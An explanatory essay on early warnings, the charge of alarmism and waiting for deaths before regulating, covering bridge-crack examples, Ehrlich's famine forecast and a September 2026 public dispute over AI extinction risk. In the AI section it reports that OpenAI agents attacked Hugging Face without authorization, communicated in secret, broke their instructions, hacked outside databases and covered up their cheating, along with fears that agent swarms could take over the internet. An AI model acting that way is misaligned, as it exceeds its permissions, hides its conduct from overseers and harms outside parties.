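# Early warnings, the charge of alarmism, and waiting for deaths before acting on new technologies

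## What an early warning is and how it can go wrong

An early warning is a claim that a technology or condition will or may cause serious harm, made before that harm has occurred. An engineer who says that a seal will fail in cold weather is issuing an early warning, and so is a biologist who says that a new kind of experiment could release a dangerous organism. The recipient, usually a company or a government agency, has to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. People may die if it waits, but acting costs money and may hold back something useful.

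People who warn early are often called alarmist, and governments often act only after someone has died. Doubting a warning can be reasonable, since many predicted disasters never happen. But some happen after people have spent years describing them quite accurately.

In a recent case, a military helicopter and an airliner collided at Reagan National Airport in Washington on January 29, 2025. On that route, pilots had been reporting near-collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for more than three decades, as Ari Schulman recounts in The New Atlantis (*If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”*, 2025). "Here is an accident waiting to happen," one of them wrote in 1991. Reporters at the Washington Post later worked out from public information that the official helicopter route passed within 15 vertical feet of the path for landing planes. The National Transportation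 Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, named systemic weaknesses and years of ignored warnings as the main causes, according to the newspaper The Republic.

### The terms

A miss is a real danger that nobody acted on in time, as at Reagan. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that turns out not to exist, or to be far smaller than the warning stated. Both terms are standard in detection theory, which grew largely out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s. A radar operator who reports every faint blip will catch more enemy bombers, but will also cause more fighters to be sent out after flocks of birds. Reporting only strong blips has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error, the operator needs a better radar or more skill in reading it.

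Alarmism means raising more alarm than the evidence available at the time supports. Everyday usage is looser. Merriam-Webster describes an alarmist as someone inclined to raise alarms "especially needlessly", and defines the adjective as spreading fear about something "not truly dangerous". That second sense depends on whether the danger was real, which may become clear only years later, whereas the narrower definition depends on the evidence the person had when they gave the warning.

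Proof in blood is a descriptive phrase, not a technical term, for treating deaths or injuries as the only evidence strong enough to justify protective action. It is related to the saying that safety rules are "written in blood", which Navy Times cites to explain why naval aviation expects witnesses to report a helicopter that nearly topples on deck or a cable that fails to stop a landing plane. The FAA speech *Pillars of Safety* urged the industry to pass on "the lessons written in blood" to drone and commercial space companies, which often have no aviation experience. People generally use the saying as a reason to respect the rules, whereas proof in blood is a standard of evidence that an institution can come to apply without anyone having chosen it.

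American aviation regulators must weigh the costs and benefits of each safety rule. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, this largely means pointing to a record of fatalities and arguing that the new rule would prevent more of them. At the time of the article, regulators valued each life a rule would probably save at about $6.4 million. At that rate, a rule costing the airlines $640 million has to save a hundred lives to break even, and without past accidents it is hard to argue that it would. At Reagan, the FAA closed the helicopter route to almost all traffic two days after the collision, though the first recorded warnings from pilots dated back 34 years.

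### Four outcomes, two of which look alike

Suppose an inspector finds a crack in a steel girder of a busy road bridge. She reports that the crack may spread and bring down the span, and she recommends closing the bridge for six weeks to replace the girder. The crack is either dangerous or harmless, and the highway authority either follows her advice or leaves the bridge open.

| | The authority closes the bridge and replaces the girder | The authority leaves the bridge open |
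|---|---|---|
| The crack is dangerous | Disaster prevented: the bridge stands, after six weeks of closure and a repair bill | Miss: the bridge collapses |
| The crack is harmless | False alarm, acted on: the bridge stands, after six weeks of closure and a repair bill | False alarm, not acted on: the bridge stands and nobody pays anything |

If the authority replaces the girder, a commuter who has sat in traffic for six weeks sees a bridge that was standing before the work and is still standing after it. He cannot see whether the crack was dangerous and the inspector saved lives, or the crack was harmless and she wasted public money. This is the source of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary afterwards because no disaster happened.

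Engineers can test a girder removed from a bridge to find out whether it was dangerous, but often there is nothing comparable to test. In the 1970s biologists paused some of the first experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), assessed the dangers, tightened laboratory safety and went ahead. No catastrophe followed. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this history fits two readings, that the scientists managed a risk responsibly or that they took a perilous step and were lucky. A third reading, which many experts held at the time, is that there was never much danger.

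Leaving the bridge open creates a similar problem, because a dangerous crack that nobody repairs looks like a harmless one until the girder gives way. Foam had struck the space shuttle on earlier flights without destroying it. When foam hit Columbia during its launch in 2003, NASA considered sending the astronauts out to inspect the damage but decided against it, partly because such strikes had come to seem routine and survivable. Columbia broke up on re-entry. As Parson puts it, a low body count does not settle whether people are managing a risk well, especially for systems that fail rarely and catastrophically, since a few decades may be too short to tell.

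The public also hears about some of the four outcomes far more than others. A collapse makes the news, along with the inspector's old report, while harmless cracks and finished repairs attract little attention. Schulman calls this "disastership bias": people mostly hear of a warning that disaster was only a matter of time after the disaster has come, while many other such warnings either never come true or lead to a repair in time. A list of famous ignored warnings is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust the next one.

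### Three questions about any warning

People arguing over a warning tend to mix up three questions: whether the evidence at the time justified it, whether it came true, and whether the proposed action's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The answers can differ, and much confusion comes from using the answer to one question to settle another.

In the bridge example, suppose records show that one in ten cracks of this kind brings down a span if nobody repairs it. An inspector who reports ten of them, and says each has a one-in-ten chance of causing a collapse, has given ten justified warnings, even though about nine of the cracks will turn out to be harmless. A colleague who predicts the collapse of every bridge he visits, without inspecting any of them, will eventually be right about one, but that warning will still have been worthless when he gave it. We could tell which of the two to listen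 to from their results over hundreds of cracks, but we could learn very little from a single result.

Many warnings are also hard to judge right or wrong because they include no date. Schulman notes that an air safety system expected to lose a major airliner once in fifty years would be the safest in history, while one expected to lose an airliner every five years would be a failure by today's standards. A pilot who says that an accident is waiting to happen could be describing either system.

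Whether the action was justified depends on the remedy as well as the danger. An inspector can be right that a bridge is cracked but wrong to want it demolished, if a weight limit would have been enough. A cheap precaution can make sense even when the harm probably won't happen. Safety authorities have limited money and staff, so they cannot act fully on every warning. Even if they choose sensibly, some of the warnings they set aside will eventually prove correct.

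Sometimes all three answers favor acting on a warning. The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, a booster engineer urged NASA to postpone the launch. The evidence was good. Crews had documented hot gas leaking past the boosters' rubber seals since the start of the program, and the shuttle had been sitting in 20-degree weather, far colder than the boosters were designed for. NASA launched anyway, and a seal failed. Postponing would have done little harm compared with the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

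In the narrow sense, a warning is alarmist if it exaggerates the evidence, whether or not the disaster then happens. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, treated the charge of alarmism this way. He checked whether the ordinary meanings of words people were using about climate change, such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible", fitted the science, and on balance he judged that they did. That answers the charge as it stood in 2008, whatever the climate did afterwards, but it does not determine how much a government should spend.

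### Why new technologies are a hard case

The bridge inspector can draw on a long history of engineers studying cracked steel. Commercial aviation has a similar record. Searle (2026) writes in *The Safety Paradox* that accident reports were among the biggest drivers of safety in the early days of flying. There are now fewer accidents to learn from, as the rate fell from one for every 268,703 flights in 2005 to one for every 760,000 in 2025. A new technology starts with no accidents to study. An empty record could mean that the technology is safe or that nobody has used it enough to find out.

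The harm may also come late. According to Parson, the benefits of an innovation are typically immediate and concrete and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and diffuse and fall on everyone. The people who gain know it, but most of those who will be worse off in twenty years do not know it yet and are in no position to lobby anyone.

Meanwhile the technology becomes harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, it would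 have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in gasoline. Seventy years later everyone could see the problems, but whole economies depended on cars.

The Collingridge dilemma explains much of the trouble with early warnings. A warning is most useful while a technology is still easy to change, which is also when the evidence for the warning is weakest. People who wait for deaths before acting get stronger evidence, but they accept that change will be difficult by then. The precautionary principle, a family of rules saying that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm, favors acting earlier.

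Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) shows how the dilemma arises in American law. Before an agency can issue a rule, it must usually answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. This takes information that the agency does not have about something new. When Wansley was writing, regulators did not know whether fracking contaminated groundwater or whether e-cigarettes helped smokers quit. So agencies wait while the industry grows and organizes. By the time an agency has its evidence, it may have lost the political support to act on it. Wansley proposes temporary moratoria during which regulators would run controlled experiments. He concedes that this would not suit every danger, because experiments with catastrophic risks may be impossible or unethical, and some harms take decades to appear.

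Because Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He also recommended keeping several options open so that a society never depends on just one. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy argues that some consequences are more predictable than others. Those of the electric car in 1990, for instance, were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars had been.

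Experience since 1980 mostly supports Croy. Parson argues that this experience refutes only the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which control is always impossible, and that a new technology need not bring a new kind of danger. Much of the harm from machines comes from fuel, fumes and waste, and chemists can often predict the effects of these before the machine is sold. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has done far less harm than many people expected, largely because engineers built in several layers of protection even though they didn't know exactly how an accident would unfold. The major exception is Chernobyl, where about 35 people died soon after the 1986 accident and later cancer deaths were projected at about 4,000.

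According to Parson, the dilemma is worst when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people choose to use it, or when nobody can say where the technology begins and ends. He lists artificial intelligence and synthetic biology among the technologies with this last problem. In such cases, a single name covers many activities with different dangers. A warning about "AI" may be sound for some of these activities and baseless for others, and a rule that targets the name can restrict harmless work while dangerous work continues under another name.

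## What the charge of alarmism claims

People who call a warning alarmist can mean any of five things. They may think the danger is improbable, that the warner has exaggerated its size, or that the danger is real but much further off than the warner says. They may suspect a motive, such as selling a product, attracting funding, gaining status or winning rules that shut out rivals. Or they may think the warning itself does harm by causing panic, distracting people from other problems or speeding up a race to build the dangerous technology. Critics often make several of these claims at once, but each needs its own evidence.

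To show that a danger is improbable, a critic has to show that similar dangers have rarely come about, or that some step leading to the harm is unlikely. A single disaster that didn't happen is weak evidence that it was improbable. To show that a warning exaggerated the damage, the critic needs a better estimate than the warner's. To show that the timing was wrong, the critic needs a date by which the warner said the harm would happen.

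Evidence about a warner's motive includes what they stand to gain, whether they said the same thing before they stood to gain it, and whether people with nothing to gain agree. Evidence about harm includes what people did or believed because of the warning. Neither kind of evidence can settle whether the danger is real, since a warner who profits may still be right and a true warning may still cause panic.

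### Paul Ehrlich's famine

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that it was already too late for any emergency program to prevent this. He doubted that India would ever feed itself, and he endorsed a plan to stop sending food to countries considered beyond saving, including India.

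Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere in the 1970s, but estimates put the decade's famine deaths at a few million, and the global death rate kept falling. Since 1968, the world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and the average person now has more to eat. India became roughly self-sufficient in grain within about a decade.

Some fear of famine was reasonable in 1968. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than ever before, and India had just been through two failed monsoons and was relying on American grain. But the evidence did not support Ehrlich's certainty in *The Population Bomb*. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat, and both countries brought in record harvests the year the book came out. Nobody could know whether the new seeds would spread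 fast enough to prevent famine. The book therefore raised more alarm than the evidence supported, and would have done so even if the rains had failed again and millions more had died.

Paul Ehrlich was plainly wrong about the number of deaths. His timing is harder to judge, because he never accepted that the danger had passed. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich, his wife and the uncredited co-author of the original book, conceded that the famines had been smaller than they expected and credited the new crops. They argued that the original book had, if anything, been too optimistic about the longer run.

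When a disaster hasn't happened by its predicted date, it may be late or it may not be coming. To tell which, we have to look at the process that was supposed to cause it. Ehrlich expected population to outgrow the food supply, but that process has weakened. The population growth rate has more than halved since the 1960s, and harvests have grown faster than the population. Climate change or exhausted soil could still cause mass hunger, but that would be a different warning and would need its own evidence.

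Ehrlich also defended the book by saying that it had prompted people to act. This is an appeal to the preparedness paradox, and part of it can be checked. Plant breeders in Mexico began work on the new wheat in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed by the mid-1960s, so the book had nothing to do with this wheat, the main reason the famine never came. Population growth also peaked in the 1960s, too early for the book to have caused the decline. Family planning programs did expand afterwards, and the book, which sold millions of copies, probably won them support. But fewer births in 1972 would have done little to feed adults in 1975. Ehrlich had also said that no program could stop the famine, so he can't consistently claim that it was avoided because people listened.

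Some of the action was also cruel. During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials who feared overpopulation sterilized millions of people, many under pressure or by force. That fear was much older than Ehrlich's book, so blaming him for the campaign would be unfair. But if India's suppliers had followed the plan he endorsed and cut off its food, his warning might have helped cause the famine it described.

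Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them. They recommend examining how a catastrophe would actually happen and what assumptions lie behind any precise-looking probability. In Ehrlich's case, that would have meant asking what the new wheat might do. They now apply this method to AI. They doubt that AI systems act on motives of their own, but point out that software can do terrible damage without motives.

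### The AI dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) quotes a statement in which Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions.

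Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Mint's summary, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he had two main reasons. The first was that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which could carry progress beyond what humans can understand or control. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each leading company, agreeing on common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian states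 where possible.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said the same day that they shared his concerns. Two days later, President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Taken literally, this means that the danger does not exist and that the people warning of it made it up. Trump offered no evidence for either claim. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but their willingness to call for such regulation is a fairly good reason to doubt that they were motivated by money.

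Vice President JD Vance focused on the AI companies' motives. He told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" to see them begging for regulation and compared it to a Trojan horse, as The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reported. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026) recounts a New York Post interview in which Vance said he feared rules that would protect the companies from antitrust law and let them behave like a cartel. He said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and was far more worried about a slow loss of privacy.

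His position shifted somewhat over the following weeks. On the All-In podcast he told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." But he added, as NDTV reported, that everyone he knew thought Amodei was sincere and was not seeking regulatory capture, or government rules written in a company's favor. *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that he accepted in an interview with NBC News that the risks of AI were real. He also said that the mood reminded him of the panic during Covid and that the response might not match the size of the danger.

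The British science writer Philip Ball objected to how the whole debate was framed. Writing in Prospect, he pointed out that warnings of this kind were years old, and he was dismayed that journalists had assumed the people who build AI know best where it will lead. In his view, the industry has long cultivated a myth of genius, and claiming to have invented something that might end the world fits that myth. Ball does see real risks in AI, including lost jobs, stolen intellectual property, the power of the companies and even help with bioweapons. He worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from these risks, none of which requires a machine that can wipe out humanity.

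Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had argued something similar in March. He wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who kept announcing the arrival of human-level AI had given the AI companies free publicity, made them rich and convinced governments that they needed the technology. Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, but he thinks the warnings dated the danger far too early and thereby brought it closer. He based part of his case on his assessment in the summer of 2025, when he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. That assessment was undercut a year later by the Hugging Face attack, in which agents communicated in secret, broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating, as Breakthrough Journal describes.

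### What the warners stand to gain

Critics who suspect a motive disagree about what it is. Salon suggests that talk of extinction flatters the companies and attracts investors, and notes that Altman warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the power grid while trying to sell them OpenAI's products. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe the alarm over AI as a moral panic, a public outcry far larger than the harm behind it. Moral panics usually start with politicians and newspapers attacking an unpopular group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that in this one the industry stirs up fear of its own product, because a product that could destroy civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable.

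David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thought the companies were afraid of lawsuits. In a post quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. The entrepreneur Messer argues in *The death of humanity* (2026) that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important.

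The example of cracked bridges can also show how much a motive should count, if there is one. Suppose that one crack in ten is dangerous, and that an independent inspector raises the alarm over nine in ten of the dangerous cracks and, by mistake, over one in ten of the harmless ones. In a hundred inspections she will raise nine true alarms and nine false ones, so each alarm has an even chance of being right.

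Now suppose that her brother owns the repair company, and she also raises the alarm over eight in ten of the harmless cracks. She will raise nine true alarms and 72 false ones. When she condemns a bridge, the chance that it is dangerous is now one in nine, barely more than the one in ten before she said anything. Her warning is almost worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make the bridge any safer. If she produces the results of a test that anyone can repeat, her brother's business has no bearing on them.

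The reasoning also applies in reverse to people who lose by speaking. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in company shares when he resigned, which is strong evidence that he believes what he says but weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

The fullest answer to the motive claim is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). It responds to three versions of the claim: that the companies are hyping their product, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want rules only a few big companies can satisfy. Alexander calls all three clearly false and gives three reasons.

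He first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

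This is good evidence against a corporate plot, because most of the people surveyed have no shares to promote. The exact figure is less reliable, since results like these depend on the wording of the question and on who responds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions an earlier survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was 5 percent. Without a matching figure for company employees, the survey also can't show that outsiders are as concerned as insiders, only that many are concerned. And it doesn't rebut Messer, since academics may enjoy feeling important as much as executives do.

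Alexander's second reason is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organizations could cooperate on it. That year he also hired a policy adviser, who outlined how OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI companies, a plan that closely resembles what Amodei proposed in 2026.

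So Amodei did not invent the danger to help sell Anthropic's shares. The dates also undermine Messer's story that people switched from predicting mass unemployment to predicting extinction in late 2023. But a sincere belief can later become commercially useful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead may find a general slowdown easier to accept than its competitors do.

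The third reason is that such a plot would be very foolish. Events in September mostly support this. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, and the US president publicly attacked the companies' leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, so the most worried ones often resign to speak. A company that used fear of extinction as marketing would have little reason to discourage such talk. Companies sometimes pursue foolish plans, so this reason is weaker than the other two, but together the three make a deliberate plot unlikely.

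Alexander's argument does not address Sacks's suggestion about liability, but it hardly needs to, because a company faces massive liability for a cyberattack only if its products can enable one. Anyone who accepts that motive has already accepted a good part of the warning. The argument also does not answer the more practical worry that Vance and Karpf share. Even if Amodei is sincere and the danger is real, an agreement among AI companies to limit their own progress might protect those companies from competition. Independent experts can agree with him about the danger without endorsing his remedy. We would have to judge the agreement by its terms, including who sets the limits and whether smaller companies can meet them.

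People who dismiss the warnings also have interests. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump in a phone call that there was excessive alarmism about AI, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. Messer co-founded a company. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats the vice president's partial skepticism as an act that other Republicans could copy in the next presidential race. Disqualifying speakers for having an interest would exclude nearly everyone who discusses AI.

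### Distraction, panic and the race

The most common complaint about the effects of extinction warnings is that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulators planning for "a future fantasy" will give up on governing the technology in front of them.

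Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

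Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is true, people who have just read about extinction should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the change in average rating after participants read the extinction headlines. The p-value in brackets is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upward because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

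| Rating | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without making them less worried about anything else. Only one result fits the distraction claim: participants rated the impact of immediate harms lower. That drop disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger group. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

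Polls from September 2026 look much the same, even with Coxon's resignation in the news. Mowshowitz reproduces figures from the pollster David Shor in which 80 percent of voters said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, while 64 percent said the same of a threat to humanity's survival.

Stilgoe is worried about regulators, who have limited time and can pass only so many rules, and the experiments and polls don't fully address that concern. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for copyright or deepfakes, even if voters can easily worry about both. To find out whether the warnings displace other work, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and budgets before and after them. The warnings could also have the opposite effect, since a legislator who first takes an interest in AI because of the risk of extinction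 may go on to deal with its other problems.

There is little evidence of panic. Shor found that public attention to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues that voters cared about. The federal response was also much milder than the school closures and travel bans of 2020. By the end of September, Trump had approved independent safety audits of AI systems under an agreement that is not legally binding.

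Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam and vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. But protesters against AI carry pictures of killer robots alongside pictures of surveillance cameras and statistics about water use, so it is hard to say how much of their anger comes from warnings about extinction and how much from nearby data centers.

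Marcus's claim that the warnings sped up the race is better supported, though his own example is weak. He says the Pentagon turned on Anthropic after Amodei refused to let it use the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Marcus suspects that talk of world-changing AI had made the government want it more. It may have, but armed forces tend to want useful technology whether or not anyone has called it dangerous. Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins" while calling the danger a hoax, so he has accepted the companies' claims about the power of their technology but rejected their warning about it.

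Better evidence comes from Amodei's own career. He was discussing the danger in 2013 and worrying about an arms race in 2017, and he now runs Anthropic, one of the companies at the front of that race. He argues in his essay that if careful people do not build the technology, humanity will lose the benefits or authoritarian powers will end up in control of it. At least until 2026, his fear of AI helped to produce another competitor rather than restraint. Nobody knows whether this made the race as a whole faster, because that depends on what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would have done without Anthropic.

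## Why people who warn early are disbelieved or disliked

People resist some warnings because the evidence for them is poor, but they also have reasons to resist warnings no matter how good the evidence is. Psychologists have studied several of these reasons in experiments, mostly with students and with little at stake. Other reasons lie in the behavior of companies, officials and scientists, and the evidence for those is mostly historical.

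### Other people's calm

In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), smoke came through a vent into a waiting room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three students sat together with no actors, somebody reported the smoke in only 38 percent of the groups. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, somebody would have done so in 98 percent of the groups.

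Most of the students who did nothing had decided that the smoke was harmless, perhaps steam or vapor from the air conditioning. In the groups of three, the students apparently took one another's calm as a sign of safety.

In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off a fire alarm while people were matching pictures, half of them in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of 50 people tested alone, 26 left. Only 9 of 50 left when a companion ignored the alarm, but 38 of 50 left when the companion did. So one person who takes an alarm seriously can also lead others to act. The companion's behavior made no clear difference to how risky people later said the situation had felt, so some of those who stayed may have been afraid of looking foolish rather than convinced that they were safe.

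Bystanders do not always hold each other back. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Leicester. Somebody stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. But people watching a fight can see that something is wrong. When a warning comes early, nobody has been hurt yet and the signs have innocent explanations, as the smoke did in the laboratory experiment. The experiment's result therefore probably applies to public warnings too, though nobody can say how strongly. The public may have years to decide and can read the evidence, while the students in the experiment had only a few minutes.

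Other people's calm is good evidence of safety if they have looked into the danger themselves. If a hundred engineers have each checked a design and none is worried, we can relax a little. But if one engineer has checked it and the other 99 are relying on him, we have only one informed opinion. The two situations look much the same from outside, and few people are able to check a new technology.

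### Dislike of the messenger

People also tend to dislike whoever brings them bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments that found this effect, and Matthew Warren describes several of them in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (2019). In one, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read the number out. Participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no influence on the draw. In another, participants imagined getting the result of a skin biopsy. When the news was bad, they thought less of the nurse who told them but not of a second nurse who was there to schedule the next appointment.

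Participants sometimes suspected the messenger's motives too. In one experiment, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong were more inclined to think the researcher who told them the result had hoped they would lose. John and colleagues suggest that people want to make sense of bad luck, and do so partly by blaming someone connected with it.

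Some of the suspicion that AI researchers have hidden motives may arise in the same way. If so, people would suspect them whether or not they had anything to gain, and the fact that many people share the suspicion is weak evidence that it is correct. In the experiments, participants disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger meant well. People who give warnings may therefore be disliked less if they show good faith, for instance by giving up money in order to speak.

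These experiments differ from public warnings because the messengers were reporting something already settled, so nobody had to decide whether to believe them. John and colleagues mostly measured how likeable people found the messenger, and a patient can dislike a doctor and still have the operation. They do worry, however, that people will turn down useful advice because they dislike the person offering it.

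### Feeling accused

Some warnings imply that the listener has done something wrong. When an engineer refuses to approve a launch, as engineers did before Challenger, colleagues who approved it may feel that she is calling them careless.

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied this kind of resentment by asking 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Of these students, 47 percent gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". On average, the students rated vegetarians as 0.3 points more moral than meat-eaters on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.9 points higher than meat-eaters. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words tended to be, with a correlation of −0.52 (−1 would be the strongest possible).

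A correlation cannot show that the expected criticism caused the dislike, so Minson and Monin ran a second study with 255 students. Some thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, while others gave their ratings first. Thinking about the criticism first lowered the ratings, but only by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. The students who did so also defended meat-eating slightly less on average, although this difference may have been due to chance. If the difference was real, a reminder of criticism can make people resent their critics while conceding part of the criticism.

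Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment, by Monin and two other colleagues, that is closer to what happens in a workplace. The task was to pick a burglar from a lineup in which the evidence pointed to the only Black man. Participants then judged another person who had refused to choose and called the task offensive. Those who had only watched liked the refuser better than someone who accused the Black man, but those who had already accused the Black man themselves disliked the refuser.

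This resentment should therefore be strongest inside the company or agency that a warning is about, where people have already approved the work or decided to stay. The general public has less reason to feel accused by a warning about a chemical plant or an AI laboratory, but may feel accused by one about something most people do every day, such as driving or eating meat.

### Judging by the outcome

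People also judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

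Across the seven pairs of cases, a successful outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, although outcomes had affected their own ratings, and one was unsure.

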